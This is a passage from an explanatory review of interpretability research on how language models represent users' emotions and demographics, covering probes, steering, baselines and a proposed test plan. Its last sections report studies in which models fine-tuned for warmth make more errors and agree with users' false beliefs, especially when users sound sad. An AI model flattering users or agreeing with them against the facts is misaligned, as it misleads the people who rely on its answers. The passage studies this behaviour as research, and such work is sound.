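| Variation on second component | 14–15% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| First component and human valence ratings ($r$) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Second component and human arousal ratings ($r$) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

With only 45 emotions to compare, the gap in valence between the two models could easily be chance. The 95% interval for Gemma runs from 0.54 to 0.85. Broad families such as anger, fear and joy also reappeared, but their boundaries were less stable because the clustering method sorted many emotions differently depending on its random starting point. Claims about which family "embarrassed" or "bored" belongs to are therefore not very reliable.

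Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated, although it looks like an even better match. An axis had to stay stable when the set of emotions or the layer changed, and arousal failed both tests. When Hollowell recomputed the components from random sets of 27 emotions, arousal no longer fell on the second component in two cases out of three, and the median correlation dropped to 0.43. Across layers, the correlation was 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it stayed positive only from layer 27.

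Much of the information about arousal is present in Gemma at layer 26, but the second component alone captures it poorly. A combination of the second and third components correlates with arousal at 0.71, compared with 0.41 in absolute value for the second alone. The two components carry similar amounts of variation (13.4% and 11.6%), so a small change can mix them or swap their order. A developer who wants an arousal reading should therefore train a probe on arousal ratings instead of using the second component.

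### How much is in the words already

The last column of the table helps show what these vectors add. Before any layer runs, a language model looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers. The embedding of "shaking" is the same whether someone is shaking with fear or with laughter. Hollowell averaged the token embeddings in each story and applied the same procedure to the averages, so word order and context played no part.

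Much of the structure among the emotion vectors was already present. The "afraid" and "scared" vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at layer 31, and the first component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48. Banning emotion words from the stories doesn't prevent this, because a story about fear still mentions sweating palms and pounding hearts more often than a story about calm. A sensible arrangement of emotion vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred what anyone is feeling.

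Hollowell concludes that arousal is the exception and that the network has to compute it, since its correlation rises from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67. That may be right, but the 0.18 is the correlation with the second component alone. In Gemma's early layers, arousal correlates more strongly with the first or third component, and the same could be true in the embeddings.

The twelve implied-emotion messages gave a worse result. When Hollowell ran them through Gemma, the right emotion's vector never scored highest. Some vectors scored high on every message. After a correction for this, the right emotion was among the top 15 every time, but Hollowell chose the correction after seeing the failure and doesn't treat the result as a finding. The test also used the last token of the user's message, where the signal was weaker in Claude too. The test doesn't show that Gemma misses implied emotion,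 but nobody has yet used this procedure on another model to reproduce the result that matters most for inferring users' emotions.

### Layer by layer

The main alternative to averaging stories is to train probes on labelled examples. Zhang and Zhong trained probes at five depths in two small models. Each probe was a small neural network that classified its input as one of six emotions or "neutral". Such a network can pick up more complicated patterns than a single direction can.

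| Depth | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 14% | 14% |
| One quarter | 64% | 74% |
| Half | 72% | 78% |
| Three quarters | 80% | 77% |
| Final layer | 79% | 77% |

Accuracy rises quickly through the layers and peaks before the final one. The authors suggest that it then drops slightly because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

The 14% in the first row is what guessing among seven options would give, but it doesn't contradict Hollowell, because the two studies read different tokens. Zhang and Zhong used only the last token, which in chat format is a formatting marker that is the same for every message. Its embedding can't carry any information about the message, so the score has to be at chance. Hollowell averaged over all the words of the stories. Only that kind of average is a useful baseline for measuring how much of a probe's success comes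 from vocabulary.

The dataset is another reason for caution. Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of one of the tested models, produced many of its about 400,000 Reddit-style posts by adding emotion to neutral comments or inventing new ones. Fewer than a quarter of the "fear" posts are unaltered comments. A model told to add fear to a sentence is likely to use more obvious signs of fear than a frightened person would.

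Zhang and Zhong also had the models reply to the posts, and trained a probe to recover the user's original emotion from activations during the reply. The probe still worked hundreds of tokens in. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. The model may continue to represent that a user is upset throughout its answer, or the probe may be detecting the apologies and reassurance that fill a reply to an angry person. The study did not intervene on the activations, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

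### Changing the activations

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) did intervene on the models' internals. They tested ten open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on about 6,800 short descriptions of real events. Crowdworkers wrote each description about a time they felt a particular emotion, so the labels are self-reports. For example, "A housemate came at me with a knife" is labelled as fear.

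The models had to choose the writer's emotion from a list of 13. They agreed with the writer roughly 40% of the time or more, compared with about 50% for human readers. Tak and colleagues then kept only the descriptions on which a model and the writer agreed, at least 2,700 per model. This is a sensible way to study how a model reaches a correct answer, but the results don't cover cases where the model misread the writer.

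In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, probe accuracy stopped improving at around layer 10. The researchers used activation patching to test whether those layers affect the model's answer. They ran the model on two descriptions with different emotions, copied some of the activations at the last token from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer switched to the first description's emotion.

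They did this separately for the different parts of each layer, including attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Copying attention's output worked best around layers 9 to 11, and in the middle layers of the other models. Overwriting the same outputs with zeros or random numbers also damaged the answers most. From layer 9, the last token's attention also shifted towards the emotionally important words in the description.

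The simplest reading is that attention in the middle layers gathers the emotional content and passes it to the last token, where the model forms its answer. The causal evidence for this is good and comes from all ten models. But it only covers models that were asked to name an emotion, and the same layers might retrieve the answer to any question about a text's meaning. The control task was about syntax and depended mostly on the final layers. A control about meaning, such as asking where the event took place, would have been more informative.

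Tak and colleagues also tested appraisal theory, an idea from psychology. It holds that emotions arise from appraisals, which are a person's judgements of what a situation means for them, such as whether it is pleasant and who is responsible for it. If the user with the nine o'clock deadline blames the chatbot for two failed attempts, they are probably angry. Guilt is more likely if they blame themselves for starting late, and a good reply would then be different.

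The crowdworkers had rated their events on 23 appraisals, so the researchers could train a separate linear probe for several of them. Because appraisals overlap, the researchers removed the part of each probe's direction that the other appraisal directions could account for, then steered the model with the remainder.

At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, raising the model's representation of pleasantness made it answer "joy" and "pride" more often, and lowering it made it answer "sadness", "guilt" and "anger" more often. Raising the representation of someone else being responsible produced more "anger" answers, and lowering it produced more "guilt" answers. The same changes had implausible effects in earlier layers and no effect in later ones.

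Appraisal theory predicts these shifts, but they don't show that the model works out appraisals first and the emotion second. The pleasantness direction pointed partly the same way as the directions for pleasant emotions, so adding it would favour "joy" even if the model never used appraisals to work out the emotion. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals and emotions may only be correlated, or that emotions may influence appraisals instead.

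### One emotional space across languages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, started with neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express different emotions. They averaged the activations over each sentence and extracted the main directions of variation, much as in the principal component analysis above. To see whether this space also fits human writing, they tested it on eight datasets, including English tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They ran these tests on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral.

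The average direction for each emotion in the human datasets was close to its counterpart in the synthetic sentences, with mean cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.94. English did only slightly better than the other languages, if at all. But linear probes that used this space to label individual human-written texts were right only 39% to 47% of the time, which is above chance but far from reliable. A chatbot has to work with single texts, which can scatter widely even when averages over thousands of them line up well.

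The first component again looked like valence. Arousal was at best the fourth, behind components that Reichman and colleagues interpreted as dominance and as approach versus avoidance. They based these labels on the order of a few emotions along each axis and didn't correlate the axes with human ratings, so the labels are tentative. Still, this result and the trouble in Gemma suggest that valence is the only axis researchers can expect to find in any model.

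They also found information about emotion almost everywhere in the network. In the base version of Llama, an average of 75% of the neurons in each layer could separate one of the basic emotions from the rest with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tak and colleagues had located emotion processing in a few middle layers. Both findings can be right, because the studies measured different things. Information about emotion can be present throughout a network while only a few layers move it to the place where the model forms its answer.

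To test causation, Reichman and colleagues trained a small add-on network for each emotion. It shifted the activations within the emotional space so that the model would name that emotion when asked about a text. In Llama 3.1 8B on English data, the share of answers naming the target emotion rose from 9% to 83%. In the other model and language combinations, it rose from about 10% to between 79% and 91%. The training also penalised changes to the final-layer activations as a whole, to preserve the meaning of the text.

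This test has the same weakness as steering. Training the add-on to produce the answer makes that weakness worse, because the add-on may have learned to use a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use.

### From stories to real users

Unlike a probe trained on chat messages, a vector extracted from stories can't have learned the quirks of a chat dataset. If it responds correctly to a user's message, the model probably has a general representation of the emotion that applies to both fictional characters and users. Sofroniew and colleagues also extracted vectors from dialogues between a person and an AI. On the messages with implied emotions, these vectors agreed fairly well with the story vectors (a mean $r^2$ of 0.66), although Claude wrote both the stories and the dialogues.

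The weakness is that the stories differ from what users write. Each story follows a character who feels one specified emotion, and the prompt required that emotion to be clear to the reader. Real users can be tired, ashamed and hopeful at once, and some of them hide it. Fiction also relies on bodily signs such as a racing heart, which people rarely mention when they ask a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet. In Gemma, sixteen fear-related vectors responded most strongly to largely the same few passages, and Hollowell compares the whole group to a single racing-heart detector.

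A classifier that works on invented text can fail on real text. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate classifier on invented dialogues to detect what a character felt even when the character didn't show it. On new dialogues of the same kind, it identified the hidden emotion from 15 options 76% of the time. On ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion, and the researchers suspected that it had learned oddities of the training data.

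The story vectors do better on this check. Hollowell compared each vector's response to its own stories with its response to 47,274 ordinary documents. The stories scored higher for all 171 emotions, by a median of 2.08 standard deviations. The gap was smallest for words like "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt", all below 1.2, probably because ordinary text contains a lot of mild distress. It was largest for words like "playful", at 3.86.

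This limits the use of these vectors as a distress alarm. If the scores of ordinary text follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags half of the "upset" stories will also flag more than a tenth of ordinary text. Vectors for more specific states, such as "desperate", may work better, but a developer would have to check.

Single words are an even worse guide than whole messages. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the highest-scoring token in all the documents was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten joy-related vectors peaked on the same digit, the "1" in a "NAME_1" placeholder that had replaced a person's name in a chat log. The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, so a monitor should average scores over a passage and ignore the peaks.

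None of these studies tested story-trained vectors against self-report labels. Tak and colleagues had such labels, but they asked the models to name the emotion and set aside the cases where the answer was wrong. A simple experiment could fill this gap, using messages in which people ask for help with ordinary tasks and the writers' own ratings of how they felt at the time. The model would process each message as a normal request, and the researcher would score its activations with vectors fixed in advance, then compare the scores with the writers' ratings. Hollowell's averaged word embeddings would be a good minimum baseline.

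## Checking that a probe reads more than the wording

The best-known evidence that a chatbot represents its user comes from Chen and colleagues' 2024 study of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Their probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, and steering with the probes' directions changed the model's answers. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier only on the words and character sequences in the same conversations, and it was about as accurate as the probes. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a probe reads more than the wording. Chen and colleagues did not probe emotion, but the same objection applies to emotion probes.

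### Role-played users and a word counter

Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. No suitable collection existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations. A typical prompt specified a male or female user and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." For each category, such as "older adult", they trained a linear probe on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest.

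Their reading probes used the added sentence that ends in "this user is", and their control probes used the end of the user's own message. Garg's classifier worked from the text alone, without a language model. Its inputs were the frequencies of single words, pairs of adjacent words and runs of two to four characters, with less weight on those that appear in many texts.

| Accuracy | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
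|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common category | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Word and character counts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Control probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe falls within the 95% interval around the word classifier's score, and every control probe falls below that score. The word classifier did just as well with only the user's side of the conversation. This is unsurprising because a program prompted to make a user's age show will tend to mention grandchildren or homework, and the word classifier can identify the age from such words alone.

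The reading probes' accuracy generally rose from layer to layer, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But a reading probe is applied at the word "is", which, like the formatting marker in Zhang and Zhong's study, is the same in every conversation and carries no information about the user at first, so accuracy would rise with depth even if the later layers only copied telltale words to that position.

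### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes reading every probe score against a ceiling as well as a floor. The floor here is the score of the word and character counts, and the ceiling is the best score that any predictor could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

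Suppose word counts reach an accuracy of 0.90, the full text would allow 0.98, and a probe scores 0.92. Then

$$U = \frac{0.92 - 0.90}{0.98 - 0.90} = 0.25$$

The probe is right 92% of the time, but this is only a quarter of the possible improvement over counting words. If counting words had been right 80% of the time, the same probe would have achieved two thirds of the possible improvement.

A model contributes by using what it learned in training to extract information from the text more effectively. If a user mentions getting a gold watch after forty years at the firm, a model may connect this with retirement. A word counter can do so only if similar phrases appeared in its few thousand training conversations. The headroom above the floor measures this contribution.

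Garg could not estimate the ceiling for the role-played chats and set it to 1. With that ceiling, the reading probes recovered 0.11 of the headroom for age, 0.27 for gender, −0.24 for education and 0.14 for socioeconomic status, and the control probes' shares ranged from −0.09 to −1.17. These figures are too unstable to mean much because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, and an accuracy of 0.94 on the 480 gender conversations in the test set has a margin of error of about ±0.02. Garg therefore relies on the raw comparison in the table.

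Garg concludes that these accuracies can't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. When the wording plainly reveals the attribute, a probe will score close to 1 whether the model forms a detailed picture of its user or only tracks vocabulary. A useful test needs conversations whose wording reveals the attribute less plainly.

The activations may add information even when the probe scores below the floor, because they may have lost some detail about the words while gaining something else. One way to check is to train another classifier on the word counts and the activations together, and see whether it beats one trained on the word counts alone. Garg did this for other models but not for these chats.

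Llama-2-Chat's existing conversations may already be good enough for a better test of the gender probes. When Garg trained the word classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, it scored 0.88 for age and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations alone, it scored 0.93 and 0.97. Garg infers that part of the cue is the style of the program that wrote the chats. That fits age and socioeconomic status, but the two scores for gender were almost the same, at 0.76 and 0.77. Llama-2-Chat's conversations probably just reveal gender less plainly. With the word classifier at 0.77, a gender probe has plenty of room to score higher.

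The same method can also give evidence that a probe reads more than the wording. Garg checked other researchers' probes that predict whether a statement is true. On statements that compare two numbers, wording alone predicts the answer with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score shows little. But a word classifier trained on those comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The published probes reached 97% with the same training and test sets, so they must have picked up something more general than the vocabulary of the comparisons.

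### What the steering result still shows

Word counts can't explain the steering results, because steering changes the model's activations, not the conversation. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they steered the model in two opposite directions, such as "female" and "male", and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its direction. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. GPT-4 got 93% to 100% right when the steering used the control probes' directions, and 80% to 93% when it used the reading probes' directions.

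Some of the effects went beyond word choice. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

So the model has directions that push its answers the way a change of user would. As with any steering result, this doesn't show that the model uses them when it isn't being steered, and neither does reading accuracy. The control probes read the attributes slightly less accurately than the reading probes but were better at steering.

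For an emotion probe, this means that a successful steering experiment doesn't make up for a missing floor.

### Conversations with real users

Chen and colleagues did test their gender probes on human writing. Without retraining the probes, they gave the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. Balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on men and on women, was 0.85 for the reading probe and 0.70 for the control probe, where chance is 0.50. The 0.85 is arguably better evidence than the original 0.94, since the probe was not trained on this kind of text. However, Garg gives no floor for this test, and phrases like "my wife" would help a word counter on Reddit too.

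*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) points out another problem with role-played users. They reveal themselves mostly through stereotypes, so a researcher can't separate what a model infers about the user from its reaction to stereotyped topics. The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates in which the user's stated identity could conflict with the stereotype of the topic. For example, a user might introduce himself as a man and then ask about clothing design, a stereotypically female hobby.

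One study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the topics were neutral, the models largely retained what users had said about themselves, although the age probe's accuracy fell to 67% for one model after six rounds. Stereotyped topics led all three models to infer a different gender from the one the user had stated. Steering with the probe's weights moved the representation back towards the stated identity. So the models do represent the user's gender, but a few questions about hobbies can override what the user said.

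Inference is much harder from real conversations than from role-played ones. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 English conversations whose users had reported their own demographics. Linear probes on two open models beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. The best macro F1 scores were around 0.40 when the probe chose among all the groups, and around 0.70 with two groups of equal size. Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model that was asked directly, did better than always naming the largest group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

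Even those modest probe scores may come partly from the topic. The researchers compared the probes with guessing, not with a word-count baseline, and people from different groups choose different topics. For example, younger users talked about job searches more often. When the researchers appended salary questions to the conversations, the topic predicted the model's advice better than the user's demographics did. Gemma's recommended salaries for two users who had discussed different topics differed by an average of $1,677 if the users belonged to the same demographic group and $1,681 if they didn't. For users who had discussed the same topic, the averages were $1,483 and $1,508.

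These were single conversations with paid participants, many of whom received a ready-made opening question. A long history of someone's own chats would probably reveal more.

Probes trained on obvious cues can transfer badly to natural conversations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* trained probes on ordinary requests with explicit cues about the user added. These probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on new requests with such cues, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.70 there.

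The labels in that study came from the models' own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so they may describe the real users poorly. The study also trained a "user vector" of 128 numbers to carry those answers into a copy of the model that had not received the conversation. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with this vector changed 78% of its answers about the user to the chosen category, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random direction. The vector was not very selective, since it also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. Still, changing the intent a model attributed to the user changed whether it refused an identical harmful request, which is harder to explain by wording than any probe's reading score.

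### The dose, the marriage and the negation

A probe meant to detect emotion may detect topic instead, just as a probe for demographics may. Most messages about a dead pet come from sad people, so a probe that detects dead pets will look like a good sadness probe. But it will wrongly detect sadness when a vet asks for help with a cremation invoice. To catch such errors, a tester has to change the emotion while changing the wording as little as possible. Sofroniew and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three ways, using emotion vectors they extracted from stories.

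In one test, a user says they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol), have no more pain and would like help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is dangerous, so the text differs by only one digit. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear systematic difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector responded more strongly to the larger dose, and the gap was pronounced at the last token before the reply.

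The digit "8" is not frightening in itself, so the model must have combined it with the drug, the unit and the rest of the message. This is very good evidence that the vector tracks more than vocabulary. But the user in this message is cheerful, and Sofroniew and colleagues say the "terrified" response reflects the model's assessment of the situation, not the emotion the speaker expresses. A vector that passes a strict test of wording may therefore not measure the user's emotion.

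In the marriage test, a user who has been married for ten years says that things have been "really hard" or "really good" lately. Both versions then describe a big anniversary party in identical sentences and ask what to do. In the early layers, the two versions differed most at "hard" or "good" and hardly at all during the party sentences. They still differed during those sentences in the late layers, and the "happy" vector was much higher before the reply in the "good" version.

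This shows that late layers carry emotional context forward into text that is itself neutral or cheerful. It is a weaker test of inference than the dose test, because "hard" and "good" are emotionally loaded and a classifier that only counts words could tell the two messages apart. Measuring only on the shared sentences doesn't fix this problem, since attention can carry the earlier word's meaning to every later token.

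To test negation, the researchers compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. In early layers, the vector for that emotion responded to the emotion word in both versions. By the late layers, its response had dropped to near zero for the negated version but stayed high for the other. A program that counts emotion words would score both versions the same, and a monitor that reads an early layer could similarly flag "I'm not feeling desperate" as desperation.

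Like the test on twelve messages with implied emotions, these tests used only a few invented messages and gave no accuracy rate, so they don't show how often the vectors match real users' emotions.

### Stories without emotion words

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) reports a larger test of wording. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short stories that each convey one of eight emotions purely through the situation. In one story about grief, a table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and across from it are a photo and a small urn. The stories for each emotion cover three topics, and each story has a neutral counterpart.

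Keeman tested the probes on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each of which had to name the emotion in every story. The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes separated emotional from neutral stories with an AUROC of about 1.000 in every model. They told the eight emotions apart with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with almost exactly 1 on texts that contain emotion words. This drop was largest in the smallest models.

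The probes might simply have separated vivid stories from flat ones. Keeman tested this with 24 detailed but unemotional stories, and the probe classified none of them as emotional. Wording still clearly affected the activations. When probes were trained on texts with emotion words, their scores dropped to between 0.81 and 0.94 on the stories without them. In four of the six models, the activations grouped more by whether a text used emotion words than by which emotion it conveyed.

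Keeman's conclusion that the results rule out keyword spotting is too broad. They rule out the spotting of emotion words, but the stories can still differ in their other words. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), released a month later, expands the set to 192 story pairs and shows such differences. In one pair, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, and in the neutral version the fund has grown by 4%. The emotional version includes the words "withdrawal form", and the neutral version includes "deposits".

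VADER, a simple sentiment scorer based on a word list, can partly separate the pairs. Keeman's test statistic implies that VADER rates a random emotional story as more negative than a random neutral one about 69% of the time. Keeman points out that VADER is reacting to words like "death" and "died", which describe the situation rather than name an emotion. Its scores even point the wrong way for most of the eight emotions. But a classifier trained on these stories could learn which situational words mark the emotional ones, so the floor is probably higher than 69%. Neither paper reports results for such a classifier.

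The new set is still a good resource for building a stricter test, because it covers six topics for every emotion and includes milder stories and vivid neutral ones. All the stories are in English, in the third person and by one author, so passing the test would show that a probe can detect the emotions of characters in Keeman's stories, but not that it can detect users' emotions.

### A test plan for emotion probes

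None of the emotion studies described so far combines a baseline trained on word counts, matched wording, held-out topics, and human-written text labeled with the writers' own reports of their emotions. A team checking a frustration probe could use all four with ordinary equipment.

The baseline takes the least work. The team trains a word-and-character classifier on the same messages and labels as the probe, and tests both on the same held-out messages. Hollowell's averaged word embeddings are a stronger baseline because they place "livid" near "furious" even if only one of them appeared in the training messages. Garg recommends reporting several baselines when no single one is obvious, and choosing them before looking at the probe's score. Training another classifier on both the words and the activations shows whether the activations add information beyond the words.

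The ideal matched pair of messages uses the same words to describe different situations, as in "They moved my deadline from the 12th to the 9th" and "They moved my deadline from the 9th to the 12th". The first user has lost three days, and the second has gained three. A program that counts single words has to give both messages the same score, so it can only guess which user is more stressed. Its expected accuracy is exactly 50%, so a probe that reliably scores higher must be using more than word counts.

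The pairs also have to differ in what the user feels. The Tylenol messages don't, because the user is happy with either dose. Human readers should check every pair, and researchers should also run the probe on vivid but unemotional messages to test whether it is just detecting lively writing.

Testing on held-out topics shows whether the probe has learned a topic instead of an emotion. The team needs examples of every emotion in every topic, including calm messages about hospitals and frustrated ones about holidays. It can then train the probe on messages about work, money and travel and test it on messages about health and family. The word classifier that sets the floor should be trained and tested on the same split. If its accuracy falls to chance while the probe stays accurate, as happened with the probes for true statements, vocabulary can't explain the probe's success.

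The final test should use messages that people wrote for their own purposes, with the writers' ratings of their own emotions, because text that programs write on demand inflates both the probe's score and the floor. Scores will be much lower on real messages. Before judging the probe a failure, the team should consider the highest score any reader could get, which is below 1 because many people don't reveal how they feel.

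The choice of ceiling can change how much a probe appears to add beyond word counts. In the SemEval competition, word counts reached a correlation of 0.584 with people's own valence ratings, and the winning GPT-5 entry reached 0.667. A probe that scored 0.62 on that data would close 43% of the gap between word counts and the ceiling if the ceiling is GPT-5's score, but only 9% if the ceiling is 1. GPT-5's score is probably below the true ceiling, so 43% is probably too high, while a ceiling of 1 is certainly too strict. Reporting both figures gives a range for the probe's contribution, and a team that reports only one should choose the lower.

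## Testing whether a user's emotion changes the answer

If a probe of a model's activations detects frustration clearly better than word counts do, this shows that the model encodes frustration, but the model may still answer frustrated and calm users the same way. A tester can check by changing only the emotional content of a message and comparing the answers, or by keeping the message the same and steering the model's activations along a direction linked to frustration.

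Changing the message shows whether a sad user gets a worse answer than a calm one, which is the practical question, but it doesn't show how any difference arises. The model may represent the user as sad and adapt its answer, or the sad words may simply make some phrases more likely. Steering tests the effect of a particular direction inside the model, but the model may not normally rely on that direction, and the direction may not represent anything about the user.

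### A matched medical question

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot, "I read that coughing hard can stop a heart attack. Is that true?" The claim is false, and anyone having a heart attack needs an ambulance. The tester asks the question in three new conversations, adding a sentence before it in two of them.

| Added sentence | Tone of the reply | Medical content |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | No, and call an ambulance |
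| "I've been repainting the kitchen this week." | Plain or chatty | No, and call an ambulance |
| "I've been feeling really low this week." | Gentler, perhaps with a kind word first | No, and call an ambulance |

The kitchen sentence is a control, because any extra text can change an answer. The tester scores tone and facts separately. A reply to the sad user fails if it suggests that coughing might help, or if it offers comfort without answering the question.

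The emotional sentence added to a question must not change the right answer. "My chest hurts and I'm terrified" would spoil the test because it suggests the user may be having a heart attack. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) had GPT-4o write single emotional sentences and told it not to alter the numbers, facts, scope or difficulty of the question that followed.

One question isn't enough, since chatbots choose their words partly at random and may answer differently when asked twice. Suppose the tester uses 500 questions, and the model gets 40 right only in the kitchen version and 22 right only in the sad version. It then makes 18 more errors in the sad version, an increase of 3.6 percentage points in the error rate. If sadness made no difference, each of the 62 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 22 would happen about 3%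 of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which ignores the questions on which both versions got the same result.

Some experiments of this kind find almost no effect. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), encouraging additions written by people raised accuracy on a set of factual questions by 2.2%, the largest change for any emotion. Angry additions lowered it by 0.1%. That drop is far too small to support the paper's suggestion that the model may have sacrificed accuracy to please a frustrated user.

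### Five models trained for warmth

The effects are much larger in models trained to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, meaning they trained them further on a small set of examples. The models were Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. The examples came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, whose 3,667 replies GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer, under instructions to keep their meaning and facts.

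The researchers then compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, MedQA tests medical knowledge, and Disinfo tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The models wrote free-text answers, and GPT-4o marked them. The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

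The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study, which has the same title, uses the coughing question as an example. Most models answer that the claim is a hoax, but a warm one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

To test the effect of emotion, the researchers added a first-person sentence to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Other additions described the user's relationship with the model or how much was at stake. In some versions, the user also stated a wrong answer as their own belief. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's belief whether or not it is correct.

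| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| What is at stake | 7.4 |
| Relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap between the warm and original models by about 4.5 points, while anger and happiness had no significant effect. Message length alone can't explain the result for sadness, because the sentences about stakes also made the message longer but left the gap unchanged.

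The 11.9 points are the difference between a model trained for warmth and its original version when both answer a sad user, not the difference between sad users and everyone else. The study therefore shows that training for warmth makes a model more sensitive to expressed sadness, but it is weaker evidence about models without that training.

According to the abstract, warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 points higher. The averages in the table all fall below or near the bottom of that range, so the range must describe the worse combinations of model, task and message. For a typical plain question, 7.4 points is the better figure. This is still a large increase, given that the original models' error rates on the four tasks ranged from 4% to 35%.

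The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The most important check used the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold, direct and unemotional style. Three models fine-tuned on these did about as well as their originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, also increased errors, but less consistently. The increase reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated false beliefs.

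This is the version *Nature* published in April 2026. The preprint of July 2025, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), has nearly the same results but makes stronger claims. It reported that sadness nearly doubled the gap, from 6.8 to 11.9 points. The published version reports a 60% increase from 7.4 points. It also adds GPT-4o to the cold-style check and changes the title to say that warmth "can" reduce accuracy.

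### The same training without the warmth

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues responded to the preprint with *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that fine-tuning itself caused most of the decline. Models trained on long, casual ChatGPT conversations may get worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone of the replies, because the training data differs so much from the test questions, a problem researchers call distribution shift.

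A cold rewrite doesn't fully test this explanation, because a terse style might improve accuracy and hide the damage. Shi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on ChatGPT's original replies. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations. The table shows how accuracy changed on the three question sets that are easiest to compare between the studies.

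| Model and training replies | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original replies | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1, warm replies | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3, original replies | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen3, warm replies | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original replies | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, warm replies | −2 | −5 | −9 |

(Changes are in percentage points.)

Training on the original replies lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points across the nine comparisons, and training on the warm replies lowered them by 5.9. These averages alone give no reason to blame warmth for the drop.

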